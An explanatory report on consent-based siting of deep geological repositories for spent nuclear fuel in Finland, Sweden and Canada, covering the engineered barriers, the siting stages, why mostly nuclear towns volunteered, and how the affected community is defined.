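# Consent-based siting of nuclear waste repositories as a model for public acceptance of risk

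## What a repository asks of its host, and why governments began to seek consent

Consent-based siting means burying nuclear waste only in a community that has agreed to take it and could have refused. Finland, Sweden and Canada have each used a version of it to choose a site for their spent fuel, the fuel removed from reactors after use. All three plan a repository, a set of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock where workers will seal the fuel and leave it permanently. No country has yet begun to dispose of spent fuel this way. The United States still has about 95,000 metric tons of it and no permanent site for any, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). Communities rarely choose to accept a hazard that lasts this long, so the practice is an obvious place to look for lessons about other risks that a few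 organisations create and many people bear, including those of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### The hazard and the barriers

Most power reactors run on ceramic pellets of uranium oxide stacked inside metal tubes. Over several years in the reactor, some of the uranium atoms split into lighter, highly radioactive fragments, while others absorb neutrons and turn into heavier elements such as plutonium. This makes spent fuel far more radioactive than fresh fuel. Ten years after removal, a person standing next to an unshielded bundle of it would still receive a fatal dose within minutes.

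How long spent fuel stays dangerous depends on which radioactive atoms it contains. Half of the atoms of a given kind decay in a time T, called the half-life, so the fraction left after a time t is 2^(−t/T). Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which account for much of the intense early radiation, have half-lives of about 30 years, so 300 years reduces them roughly a thousandfold. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so some 6% of it remains after 100,000 years. By then the fuel does much less harm at a distance, and the worry is that someone might swallow or inhale a little of it, most plausibly through well water. Planners use different timescales. Finland intends to isolate its fuel for at least 100,000 years, while the Canadian government's description of its project has a post-closure period of up to a million years, as the Fort Frances Times' *Guidelines in place to state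 impacts of nuclear waste site* (2026) reports.

The Finnish and Swedish designs are nearly the same. Fuel goes into an iron insert inside a thick shell of copper, which corrodes very slowly in deep groundwater because the water holds almost no oxygen. Workers surround each canister with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, closes gaps and lets water move only very slowly. The rock keeps the canisters away from people, weather and ice sheets. At Olkiluoto, on Finland's west coast, the rock is 1.9 billion years old and the tunnels lie about 430 metres down. Canada would use smaller copper-coated steel containers and bury them deeper, between 650 and 800 metres down.

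The barriers back one another up. For waste to reach a well, water would have to get through the clay, breach the copper, dissolve the ceramic, and then carry the dissolved material back through the clay and up through hundreds of metres of rock. Engineers set out this argument, with supporting measurements and calculations, in a safety case, the structured evidence that a facility meets its safety requirements. Much of the evidence is indirect, since nobody can run a test for 100,000 years. For example, if water deep in the rock has been there for a very long time, it has probably not been flowing to the surface. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) now makes this argument for its site, though on limited sampling, according to NetNewsLedger's *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review* (2026).

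For the people who live above it, a repository is first of all a very long industrial project. The Canadian one would take about 160 years, from clearing the ground to monitoring after closure. In Finland, Posiva, the company building the repository, plans to bury up to 60 canisters a year until the 2120s, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva will then fill and close the tunnels, and responsibility for the fuel will pass from the company that sought the host's agreement to the Finnish state. Much of the waste also comes from elsewhere. Eurajoki, the municipality that contains Olkiluoto, will take fuel from Loviisa on the south coast as well as from its own reactors. The Canadian hosts have no reactors and would take the whole country's used fuel, about 5.9 million bundles.

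### From announcing a site to asking for one

In the 1970s and 1980s, governments and nuclear companies mostly treated choosing a site as a question for geologists. Experts compared rock formations, then the state or the industry picked a site, announced it and defended it against objectors. Critics later called this approach "decide, announce, defend". Gorleben in Germany and Yucca Mountain in the United States are its best-known examples.

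Sweden tried a mild form of the same thing. The country's nuclear power companies had set up a joint company, SKB, to deal with their waste, and from 1977 to 1985 geologists drilled at study areas around the country. A test borehole does almost no harm, but to the people living beside it, it could easily look like the first step towards a repository that nobody had asked them about. Olsson's slides on SKB's work, *Experiences from consent based siting in Sweden*, describe protests against drilling as common at the study sites and give the example of Almunge, a village near Uppsala, in 1985.

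SKB concluded from those years that crystalline rock good enough for a repository could probably be found in most parts of Sweden. It also concluded that it could not site a repository without local acceptance, so the process would have to be voluntary.

The second conclusion depends heavily on the first. If many places have suitable rock, an implementer (the body that must find the site and build the repository) loses little by looking only where people are willing. Where suitable rock is scarce, the same policy could mean settling for a worse site or finding none. Critics often object that voluntary siting selects for willingness when it ought to select for geology. Sweden addressed this by asking for willingness first and then choosing among the remaining places based on their geology. In 2009, SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn, mainly, according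 to Olsson, because Forsmark had considerably better conditions for long-term safety.

This is SKB's own account, given after it had its site, and should be read with caution. Its argument is also a practical one. SKB concluded that it could not build without local acceptance, which falls short of saying that residents had a right to refuse. The practical case is strong because a forty-year project has to survive about ten national elections, and determined local opposition needs to win only once to stop it. But an implementer or government that seeks consent because projects fail without it has less reason to seek it once it finds another way to build, while one that thinks residents are entitled to refuse has to ask them regardless. The two motives lead to the same conduct for most of a siting process, so it can be hard to tell which one is behind it.

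### The stages, and what a community can do at each

The national programmes differ in law and in detail, but most follow roughly the same order.

Consent-based siting starts when the implementer publishes its criteria and invites communities to learn more, or approaches municipalities directly, as SKB did in 1995 when it asked Östhammar for permission to investigate there. A community can ignore the invitation or ask questions without committing itself. Canada opened its process in 2010, and 22 communities came forward to learn about the project, according to NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024).

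Screening comes next and is mostly desk work. Geologists search existing maps and records for anything that would rule a place out, such as too little sound rock or valuable minerals that later generations might dig for. At this stage the community can supply local knowledge or withdraw from the process, but it has little else to do.

A feasibility study examines the places still under consideration in more detail, covering roads, land use, jobs and the local economy as well as the rock. SKB carried out eight such studies between 1993 and 2002. A community can start to develop its own expertise at this stage, and it has good reason to, because until then nearly everything it knows about the project comes from the organisation that wants to build it. Östhammar municipality set up a body of local politicians and civil servants in 1995 to read the documents, advise the municipal board and talk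 with the public.

The next stage is a site investigation, which takes years and involves drilling deep boreholes to measure the rock's fractures, strength and groundwater. SKB investigated Oskarshamn and Östhammar from 2002 to 2009. The physical work was much the same as the work that had drawn protesters in 1985, but this time both municipalities had agreed to it. During this stage, a community can set conditions on access and question the results as they arrive, and it can usually still withdraw.

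The community then decides, by council vote, referendum or whatever procedure it uses. Safety findings should be available by then. Gierszewski (2025) writes in *What is next for Canada's deep geological repository project?* that the NWMO published its studies of the candidate sites in 2022 and 2023 so that communities could use them in deciding whether they were willing. The Township of Ignace confirmed its willingness in July 2024 and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Anishinaabe First Nation, in November. Both decided before the NWMO had applied for any licence. Östhammar's council said yes in 2020, nine years after SKB had applied, so it could draw on the authorities' review of that application. A late decision rests on better information, but it comes after everyone involved has spent years and a good deal of money on the site.

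The final step is licensing. The regulator judges the safety case, and the government or a court gives formal permission. Residents can comment and speak at hearings, but they can usually no longer stop the project by refusing consent. The host's agreement cannot make an unsafe site acceptable, so a regulator that finds the safety case inadequate should reject the site even if the community is willing.

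| | Finland | Sweden | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | Posiva, owned by the power companies TVO and Fortum | SKB, set up by the nuclear power companies | NWMO, a not-for-profit that the owners of the waste pay for |
| Safety regulator | Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) | Radiation Safety Authority | Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission |
| Other permission | Government grants the licence | Government approval and an environmental court permit | Federal impact assessment, plus Wabigoon Lake's own review |
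| Host | Eurajoki | Östhammar | Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and the Township of Ignace |

In all three countries, the nuclear industry funds the body that asks for consent, and that body needs the host to agree. The regulator is the only technical authority in the process that is not responsible for building a repository, so much of the host's protection depends on the regulator's willingness to delay the project.

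### Where the three programmes stand in December 2026

Finland is furthest ahead, but its regulator, STUK, did delay the project. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and the ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, but it arrived in August 2026. Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026) reported that a full rehearsal from August 2024 to January 2025 showed that the plant needed improvements before it could open. STUK found that the facility met the legal safety requirements, and the government granted the licence on 22 October 2026.

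The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters, and runs to the end of 2070. Burying that much would take 55 years even at the full rate of 60 canisters a year, so Posiva will need a further licence to finish. Before disposal can start, Posiva must complete commissioning tests, and STUK must inspect the plant and approve the results. Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027, but Posiva has given no detailed schedule. Within ten years, Posiva must give STUK a new safety assessment and an updated case for long-term safety.

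The Swedish government approved the Forsmark repository in January 2022. The environmental permit followed in 2024, and SKB broke ground in January 2025. The Radiation Safety Authority must approve a safety report before SKB can begin work underground. World Nuclear News' *Skanska contracted for Swedish repository expansion work* (2026) reports a contract worth about SEK 1 billion for new caverns at a separate repository at Forsmark, which takes low- and intermediate-level waste.

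Canada has a site but is years from building a repository. The NWMO chose the Revell site, between Wabigoon Lake and Ignace in northwestern Ontario, on 28 November 2024, and the federal impact assessment opened on 5 January 2026. The final guidelines, which list what the NWMO must study, came out in July. The NWMO's *Regulatory process* estimates that public hearings will be held in 2029, a decision will be made in 2030 and construction will start in 2033. The first fuel would go underground in the 2040s.

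The order of events in Canada may soon change. In June 2026 the federal government began the process of listing the repository as a project of national interest under the Building Canada Act, a 2025 law meant to speed up large projects. World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026) quotes the government as saying that listing would shift the federal review from whether the repository should go ahead to how. The campaign group Nuclear Waste Watch says listing would guarantee approval and bypass the impact assessment, in a statement carried by nuclear-news' *Designating Nuclear Waste Management Organization's Deep Geological Repository* (2026). According to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), the nearby city of Dryden, which has no hosting agreement with the NWMO, has asked the government not to list the project but has not publicly opposed the repository itself.

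The group's charge is partly right. Rinne (2026) reports in *Feds publish notice to list nuclear waste project under Building Canada Act* that a federal spokesperson accepted that the question would move from whether to build the repository to how, but the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission would keep its power over licences. The government must also consult Indigenous peoples before it lists any project, and the NWMO has promised to comply with the conditions that Wabigoon Lake sets through its own review. Still, according to the NWMO's *Regulatory process*, the two communities agreed in 2024 to enter a regulatory process as potential hosts. That process had yet to decide whether the repository should be built, and a listing would largely settle the federal answer before the hearings. *Ottawa Extends Public Consultation on Nuclear Waste Project Designation* (Melgund Recreation, 2026) reports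 that the government has extended the deadline for public comments to 15 January 2027.

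## How communities came forward, and why most already had nuclear plants

Finland and Sweden will both bury their spent fuel beside a nuclear power plant, though both began by searching nationwide. In Canada, neither host community has a reactor, but the other finalist, South Bruce, is close to one of the world's largest nuclear plants. The usual explanation, that nuclear towns are less afraid of nuclear waste, is part of the reason. Whom the implementers asked, and in what order, also matters, and the three countries differed a good deal on both.

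### Sweden writes to everyone

In October 1992, SKB wrote to all 286 Swedish municipalities. It described its plans and invited councils to get in touch if they wanted to know more or would allow a feasibility study. Replying did not commit a municipality to anything. The study would use existing geological data, with no drilling, and the municipality could withdraw afterwards even if its rock looked suitable.

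According to Elam and Sundqvist's *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (2006), only a handful of municipalities replied to SKB's letter, all in the thinly populated northern interior. The municipalities with nuclear facilities already dealt with SKB and did not think the letter was seriously meant for them.

The government's reviewers disliked SKB's whole approach. SKB relied on its claim that most parts of Sweden have good enough rock. The Geological Survey had already replied that this might be correct, but that SKB had too little evidence to say so. The Nuclear Power Inspectorate, then the safety regulator, wanted SKB to compare regions systematically. It warned that holding talks with places that could never be suitable might lead people to suspect SKB of playing municipalities off against each other. SKB added some general criteria when the government told it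 to, but otherwise kept its approach.

Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, agreed to studies in 1993. SKB paid for and was responsible for each study, and two of its managers sat on each steering committee with two local politicians. Many residents thought their council had become too close to the company. In 1995 Storuman's voters rejected any further part in the search, and in 1997 Malå's did the same by a narrower margin.

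SKB complained that people in Storuman had made up their minds too soon. A survey there found that 55% of voters had decided how to vote when they first heard of the plan, and that only 30% changed their minds during the study. SKB concluded that attitudes rested on emotion. Elam and Sundqvist reply that SKB had decided just as early, since it believed before studying Storuman or Malå that almost any municipality would do. In its final reports, SKB used identical wording to say that each might have areas with good prospects. Yet most of Malå's bedrock contains ores and minerals worth extracting, and the fuel would have had to pass through two municipalities that had refused to allow it.

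Another, simpler reading of the survey is that some objections did not depend on what the studies found. Many residents asked why the north should take the waste when all the reactors were in the south. SKB's studies never addressed that question, so residents who objected on those grounds had no reason to wait for the geological results.

### The turn to nuclear municipalities

With no more volunteers, SKB published a review in May 1995 of the five municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. SKB ruled out Kävlinge because of its geology and approached the other four. Östhammar agreed within four weeks. Varberg, which has the Ringhals reactors, had a minor earthquake at about the time the invitation arrived, and its council voted no. Nyköping, which has a nuclear research centre at Studsvik, made no formal decision and let SKB proceed. Oskarshamn spent 17 months consulting its residents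 and then agreed, with conditions.

Since the 1980s Oskarshamn had housed Clab, the store for all Swedish spent fuel until a repository is ready, so it needed SKB to find a permanent place. It could also see that SKB was running out of places to ask. Elam and Sundqvist describe this as something like a mutual hostage situation. Oskarshamn used its position to demand that the programme for the study have its council's approval, and that everyone respect any later decision to leave.

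SKB then turned to the neighbours of these towns. In 1998 it told Tierp about a possible site within its borders, 10 km from the Forsmark power station, and Tierp accepted a study within weeks. SKB contacted Älvkarleby about using its harbour and found that its leaders wanted a full study. Hultsfred, inland from Oskarshamn, agreed in 1999, bringing the total to eight studies.

| Municipality | Nuclear link before the study | How it entered | What happened |
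|---|---|---|---|
| Storuman | None | After the 1992 letter | Voters declined in 1995 |
| Malå | None | After the 1992 letter | Voters declined in 1997 |
| Östhammar | Forsmark reactors and a repository for less radioactive waste | SKB invited it in 1995 | SKB chose it in 2009 |
| Nyköping | Studsvik research centre | SKB invited it in 1995 | Council withdrew in 2001 |
| Oskarshamn | Reactors and Clab | SKB invited it in 1995 | SKB investigated it but chose Östhammar |
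| Tierp | Neighbour of Östhammar | SKB invited it in 1998 | Council declined in 2002 |
| Älvkarleby | Close to Östhammar | SKB invited it in 1999, after talks about its harbour | Dropped out when Tierp declined |
| Hultsfred | Neighbour of Oskarshamn | SKB approached it in 1997 | SKB did not select it for drilling |

In November 2000, SKB announced that it wanted to drill in Östhammar, Oskarshamn and Tierp, before some municipalities had finished responding to its draft findings. The rush angered people in Tierp, and the council there narrowly declined. Hultsfred's leaders complained that SKB had not chosen their municipality, and believed that a broad majority of their council would have agreed to drilling, according to *The Municipalities* (2004), a report by KASAM, the Swedish government's advisory council on nuclear waste.

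### How geology decided between the last two

From 2002, SKB had two sites to compare, Forsmark in Östhammar and Laxemar in Oskarshamn. *Site selection* (2011), part of SKB's licence application, states that the company would choose the site with the better prospects for long-term safety, and would consider other advantages only if it found no decisive difference in safety.

At the planned depth, Forsmark's rock has far fewer water-carrying fractures than Laxemar's. Flowing water can slowly wash away the clay around a canister, which lets the copper corrode faster. SKB calculated that only a few canisters at Forsmark could ever be damaged, the first after hundreds of thousands of years. At Laxemar, more could be damaged, and sooner. SKB thought a safe repository was still possible at Laxemar but would be hard to build for the number of canisters it needed. Forsmark's rock also conducts heat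 better, so workers can place the canisters closer together and dig less. Forsmark's main drawback is high stress in the rock, which could make the walls of the canister holes flake.

Laxemar was more convenient because Clab was nearby and fuel would not have had to travel by sea to reach the repository. SKB gave up those advantages, which is good evidence that it chose the final site for its geology.

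Sweden's list of candidate sites came down to two places, both beside nuclear power plants on the coast. Bråkenhielm (2010), in *The Swedish Process for Selection of a Site*, asked on behalf of the government's advisory council whether local acceptance had counted for too much. Without an inland candidate, nobody could closely compare groundwater flow inland with flow near the coast. SKB responded by comparing Forsmark with sites where it had drilled in earlier decades, and found none that offered significantly better prospects.

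That is reasonable evidence that Forsmark is a good site, but it does not explain why SKB passed over Hultsfred. Hultsfred was inland and willing, and in 2001 the government had said that SKB should not exclude it before dealing with the regulator's questions about its rock. SKB's decision about where to drill prevented the comparison.

### Finland screens first and asks later

Finland began by screening for suitable rock. In 1983 the government gave the power companies until the end of 2000 to choose a site. TVO, which owns the reactors at Olkiluoto, used maps, satellite images and geophysical data to search the whole country for large blocks of sound rock between the major fracture zones. It then ruled out areas that were densely populated, protected or otherwise unsuitable. By 1985 it had about a hundred candidate areas. It also considered Olkiluoto, because its reactors and their fuel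 were already there.

From 1987 TVO drilled in five municipalities: Eurajoki, Kuhmo, Hyrynsalmi, Sievi and Konginkangas, which later became part of Äänekoski. In 1992 it dropped Hyrynsalmi and Sievi, where the rock looked more complicated and harder to describe with confidence.

Loviisa became the fourth finalist because of a change in the law. The owner of its reactors had been sending spent fuel to Russia, but in 1994 parliament banned exports of nuclear waste from the end of 1996. The two power companies set up Posiva to deal with their fuel together, and in 1997 Posiva added Loviisa to the list. Two of the four finalists were therefore nuclear municipalities, and each was on the list at least partly because of its power plant.

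Posiva concluded that all four sites could hold a safe repository, so it could choose among them on other grounds. In 1999 it chose Olkiluoto because most of the fuel was already there, which would reduce transport, and because it had more room for tunnels than Loviisa. It also helped that local support was stronger in Eurajoki and Loviisa than in Kuhmo and Äänekoski. Eurajoki's council had officially opposed final disposal until the mid-1990s, but in January 2000 it agreed to the repository.

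Eurajoki did not volunteer, and geologists had been studying Olkiluoto for well over a decade by the time its council voted, but its agreement still mattered because it could have refused. Storuman and Malå did volunteer, after an open letter. Östhammar falls somewhere in between, as it ignored the letter and then accepted an invitation addressed to it.

### Canada opens the door and 22 communities come in

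Canada's process came closest to real volunteering. The NWMO's *Moving Forward Together* (2010) divided it into nine steps:

1. The NWMO publicises the search.
2. Communities ask to learn more, and the NWMO screens out those that are plainly unsuitable.
3. The NWMO carries out preliminary assessments with the communities that remain, first at a desk and then in the field.
4. Surrounding communities join in, and the NWMO evaluates the sites in detail.
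5. Communities with suitable sites decide whether they are willing, and on what terms.
6. The NWMO signs an agreement with one of them.
7. Regulators review the project.
8. The NWMO builds an underground demonstration facility.
9. It builds and operates the repository.

Communities could enter the process easily. Wawa, a northern Ontario town with no reactor, entered when its council wrote to the NWMO in May 2011 to express interest. The NWMO presented its plans to a special session of the council on 19 July. Nine days later Northwatch, an environmental coalition, held a two-hour workshop at the Wawa Motor Inn, according to The Algoma News' *Nuclear Waste Workshop Offered Wawa an Alternative to Industry Information* (2026). Northwatch had already held sessions in five other northern towns. Its spokesperson, Brennain Lloyd, said that the communities were only at the start but would soon have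 to decide whether to go further.

The NWMO's site selection director, Joanne Jacyk, told Krasowski in *Range of nuclear waste possible for 2nd site* that the number of entrants had surprised the organization a little. Six of the 22 were in the farming country around the Bruce nuclear plant on Lake Huron. The other 16 were in northern Ontario and Saskatchewan, mostly in places that depended on mining and forestry. None had a power reactor within its own boundaries. In Canada, as in Sweden, the open invitation mainly attracted remote places with no nuclear industry.

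The NWMO then reduced the list over about eight years. The NWMO's *Step 3* says that communities could withdraw at any point during the studies, and that the NWMO might also narrow the search itself as results came in. The NWMO dropped most of the communities that left. In late 2019 it cut the list from five areas to two, as Saugeen Times' *NWMO siting process continues in two areas for safe management of* reported. One was around Ignace, and the other covered two neighbouring municipalities near the Bruce plant, Huron-Kinloss and South Bruce. The choice between those two municipalities depended on where landowners would make enough land available. They did so in South Bruce, which became the second finalist in January 2020.

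Opponents in South Bruce thought the community had much less control than the nine steps implied. Protect Our Water Ways, a local group, argued that the NWMO drove the process and had designed it to manage opinion until a small group of decision-makers, such as a majority of the council, voted yes despite residents' objections. The NWMO is also hard to scrutinise. It had a budget of $187 million in 2024 but is not subject to access-to-information requests, according to Research Money's *Selecting Canada’s nuclear waste disposal site*.

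The group was right that the NWMO wrote the steps and decided who stayed on the list. Its prediction about the council was wrong, because South Bruce let its residents vote, and they narrowly said yes. The NWMO chose the other site a month later.

### Why nuclear towns say yes

Sweden offers a rough test of how much more willing nuclear towns are. Of the four nuclear municipalities that SKB invited, three let it carry out a study and two went on to accept drilling. SKB's letter to all 286 municipalities led to two studies and no site. Some of this large difference may reflect how SKB made contact, since it approached the nuclear municipalities directly but sent most others only a circular. SKB also directly approached three municipalities that had no nuclear facilities but had neighbours that did. All three accepted a study, and two of them, Hultsfred and Älvkarleby, were still favourable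 when SKB dropped them or lost interest. These numbers are tiny, and people there may well have had friends or jobs at the neighbouring plant, but they suggest that nuclear towns appeared more willing partly because SKB approached them directly.

Local leaders attribute their towns' willingness to familiarity with the nuclear industry. In December 2003 the chairman of Oskarshamn's executive board, speaking for Östhammar too, put long experience of working with the industry first in a joint statement of the two towns' position, which KASAM reproduces. Politicians who favour a project will naturally describe their town that way, so events in the early 1980s are better evidence. In those years SKB had the police remove protesters from drilling sites elsewhere in Sweden, while Oskarshamn and Östhammar accepted nuclear facilities with little argument, Clab in Oskarshamn and a repository for less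 radioactive waste in Östhammar. But familiarity seems only to make acceptance possible, not likely, since Varberg knew the industry just as well and refused, and Eurajoki's council opposed final disposal for years while reactors ran in its own municipality.

Trust in the operator, SKB, explains the towns' participation less well. Elam and Sundqvist read Östhammar's quick answer as a sign of faith in SKB as a local employer, which fits this explanation. But Nyköping, which deferred to SKB more than any of the others, had left by 2001. It had signed no agreement, claimed no say over the study, and joined SKB in taking about 2,000 residents on bus trips to see SKB's facilities. Before it left, tensions had grown within the municipality over how little influence it had kept. Oskarshamn, which questioned SKB the hardest, stayed to the end. In the 2003 statement, Oskarshamn and Östhammar named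 the regulators as their independent experts, so they trusted, at least in part, that somebody competent was checking SKB's work.

Jobs and tax income matter, but in different ways in different places. The prospect of work attracted Storuman and Malå, where much of the public debate weighed new jobs against damage to tourism, but the voters still said no. In a town with a nuclear plant, many people depend on the industry for their wages, so a repository protects livelihoods they already have, which is probably easier to defend in a local campaign than a promise of new jobs. The leaders of Östhammar and Oskarshamn said they would not discuss compensation until the safety question was settled. This was a sensible public position, and we can infer little from it about their motives.

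One explanation is that these communities already had the waste. Most places can refuse a repository and have no nuclear waste, but if Oskarshamn refused, it would keep the whole country's spent fuel in Clab for as long as nobody else would take it. The two towns' joint statement rejected the idea that interim storage might become permanent. The same reasoning applied in Eurajoki once Finland had banned exports. The explanation doesn't fit Östhammar well, although that is the town that will host the Swedish repository. Östhammar was sending its spent fuel to Oskarshamn and would now get it back along with everyone else's, so stored waste cannot be the main reason there.

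The remaining explanation is the implementer's own preference. SKB turned to nuclear municipalities because they had infrastructure, skilled people and, it hoped, residents who would cooperate. Posiva chose the place where most of the fuel already was. If an implementer mostly asks nuclear towns, its host will probably be a nuclear town, regardless of how other places would have answered. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence about public attitudes than it first appears, though this does not show that the towns' agreement was insincere.

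### The charge of dependence

Andrew Blowers and Pieter Leroy argued in the 1990s that hazardous industries end up in places that are remote, economically weak and short of political influence, and that the industries then reinforce these conditions because other employers stay away. They called this process peripheralisation. On this view, a nuclear town agrees to a repository because it has few other prospects, and agreeing reduces those prospects further.

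Elam and Sundqvist have a similar worry about Oskarshamn, which had started to call itself "The Municipality with Energy!" They think Clab may have locked the town into one kind of economic development, and they ask what other possibilities the town has neglected. They also think the town's enthusiasm had a disadvantage for the rest of the country, because a company with such an attractive offer has less reason to look for other sites or other methods of disposal.

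The charge of weakness does not fit Oskarshamn well, however. Because SKB had so few alternatives, the town was able to obtain money from the national waste fund to build up its own expertise, and its demands helped to bring about new legislation on how municipalities take part. Östhammar was in much the same position but asked for far less. Both towns seem dependent on the industry, but how much power each had over SKB depended a good deal on what its politicians chose to do.

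### The hosts without a reactor

Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation are exceptions, because neither has a reactor or any stored fuel. The repository site is 21 km from the First Nation and 43 km from the town of Ignace, according to Link2Build's *NWMO releases initial description for nuclear fuel storage facility*.

Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation most weaken the explanation that communities come forward because they already have nuclear waste stored nearby, since both could have refused and neither had spent fuel in the area. They also show that a community can be willing to host a repository without having lived beside a nuclear plant, although Ignace had about 14 years between entering the process and confirming its willingness, long enough to become familiar with the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO). Implementers do not always prefer nuclear areas either. The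 NWMO chose the northern site even though it had a willing municipality near the Bruce plant.

The economic explanation still applies to Ignace, a town of little more than a thousand people that had lost much of its mining work. World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026) reports that the NWMO is now planning a C$50 million Centre of Expertise there. Ignace has the remoteness and economic need that Blowers and Leroy describe, but not the existing nuclear industry. Municipal jobs and taxes explain much less about the choice made by Wabigoon Lake, which decided as a nation with rights over the land.

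### What the NWMO would change next time

Canada now has to repeat this process for a second repository. The first will take used fuel from the existing reactors, but the country also has intermediate-level waste, such as reactor parts and filters, and some high-level waste from making medical isotopes. The second repository may also take fuel from future reactors. In June 2025 the NWMO opened two years of consultation on how to find a site, and it expects to start the search in 2028 (NWMO, 2025).

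Communities would again come forward by asking to learn more, and safety and willingness would remain the main criteria. The biggest change is that the NWMO's *Intermediate- and high-level waste projects* puts Indigenous communities at the front of the consultation. In the original search, municipal councils made most of the early approaches, and the NWMO then had to work out its relations with the First Nations whose lands were involved. The document also says that the project will go ahead only with the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous communities, the standard in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Communities would decide for themselves how to show whether they are willing.

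The NWMO's *Planning Canada's Second Deep Geological Repository* (2026), slides for a conference of Ontario municipalities, adds that communities could withdraw until a final decision. It also lists three possible arrangements: a new location, the same location as the first repository, or a combination. A new location would have to be in a province with a current or prospective interest in nuclear energy. The NWMO would consider the first site only if its existing hosts expressed interest. If they did, Canada would be following Sweden, which in 1995 turned to communities that already had a nuclear project and knew the company behind it.

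The NWMO has not settled how to start the process. In its slides, it asks municipalities what an expression of interest should include and what it should do if 30 communities apply. Jacyk is concerned about how to make the process fair to all 30. With only one site, nearly all could spend years on studies and local arguments and end up with no repository. The 21 communities that missed out last time went through some of this. South Bruce is already being careful. Its council asked staff in July 2025 to comment on the new proposal, but the municipality's chief administrator said this was "not an expression of interest", according to CK News Today's *South Bruce staff to report on NWMO's plans for second nuclear waste* (2025).

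## Who counts as the affected community

A council that expresses interest in a repository can speak only for the people inside its boundary, but groundwater and truck traffic cross that boundary. Every siting process therefore has to settle who decides, who may only comment, and who is only informed. This choice can determine whether a repository is approved. A town that expects jobs and payments may agree to a project that the wider district would reject because it would get much of the traffic and little of the money.

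### Rules for drawing the line

Finland and Sweden use municipal boundaries to decide which community can veto a repository. Under the law that applied when Eurajoki voted in 2000, the Finnish government could not approve the repository unless the host council agreed. The government also had to ask neighbouring municipalities for their opinions, but they could not block the project. One of them was Rauma, a town about 13 km from Olkiluoto with several times Eurajoki's population. In Sweden, as KASAM explains, the veto belongs to the municipality where the storage or disposal facility would stand. Tierp's boundary runs close to the Forsmark power station, but only Östhammar could veto a repository there.

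The main merit of this rule is that the boundary existed before anyone proposed a repository, so nobody could draw it to get a particular answer. The rule also gives the decision to a council that residents can vote out. It puts neighbouring municipalities at a disadvantage, at least on paper, though some seem not to have minded. In 2003, local leaders in Östhammar and Oskarshamn complained to KASAM that neighbouring municipalities took too little interest in the question.

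The NWMO's 2010 siting plan defined the host as the "local geographic community" that would contain the facility. This resembles the Nordic rule, except that the Revell site is on provincial land outside any municipality. Ignace became a host because it asked to learn about the project in 2010 and the NWMO then looked for suitable rock in the surrounding area. This looser rule let the NWMO search beyond a town's limits and allowed a First Nation to be a host in its own right. It also gave the NWMO considerable discretion over whose agreement it needed. The NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area* says that the project can proceed only with the "involvement" of surrounding communities, which is much less than a right to refuse.

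Under the 2018 policy for England, the "potential host community" consists of the council wards that would contain the repository's surface or underground works or associated development, experience direct physical effects, or lie on the transport route as far as the nearest port, railhead or major road. The residents of these wards take the final test of public support. The British government adopted this definition after Cumbria's county council ended a search in 2013 that two of its boroughs wanted to continue. The definition gives people beside the access road a vote that they would not have in Sweden, but excludes people elsewhere in the same council area. Its weakness is that the electorate depends on the developer's design. Moving an entrance or a railhead may change which wards qualify, so nobody can set the final boundary until the design is fairly advanced.

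Neither of these rules would work well at Revell. The Swedish rule would give no municipality a veto, because none contains the site. A rule like the British one might well exclude Ignace as too far away, and a few dozen people in the nearest settlements could end up deciding for the whole country.

### The neighbours of the Revell site

The community nearest to the Revell site is Melgund, an unincorporated township 12 km away with 49 permanent residents, as Ekman (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a done deal’*. Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation are both farther from the site.

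| Community | Approximate distance from the site | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Melgund | 12 km | May comment, no vote |
| Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | 21 km | Host |
| Ignace | 43 km | Host |
| Dryden | 50 km | May comment, no vote |
| Atikokan | 85 km | May comment, no vote |

Eagle Lake First Nation, whose traditional territory also includes the site, is not a host either.

Melgund has no municipal government, only a local services board. Bell, writing on the board's behalf in *Recommendations for Socio-Economic and Transportation Risk Mitigation*, says its settlements lack the tax base, funding and services of a town like Ignace. The board's chair, Pat Daignault, told Ekman in spring 2026 that it was nice to be recognised at last. Melgund now plans to hire a lawyer. One person who lives 10 km from the site filed a comment with the federal assessors as *Melgund Township Resident*.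 The resident objects that members of Wabigoon Lake received payments while people closer to the site got nothing, and also points out that a scheme to protect property values helps only those who sell and leave.

It is unclear who could consent for Melgund. Its recreation committee claims to write for the residents, but another comment, *Dubious claim of “submission is submitted by and on behalf of residents”*, replies that the township has never held a vote on the repository. If the affected community is defined more broadly, someone must be able to consent for each place added, and a place without a council may have nobody with that authority.

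Dryden's complaint is about social and economic effects much more than radiation. The city is a regional service hub, so people who come to build or run the repository would use its public services. According to nuclear-news, the city says the NWMO predicts in its own assessments that Dryden will see significant social and economic effects, yet Ignace has a hosting agreement and Dryden has none. This seems to give Dryden a strong claim to money and planning help but a weaker claim to a veto, since a payment could compensate for most of the harm.

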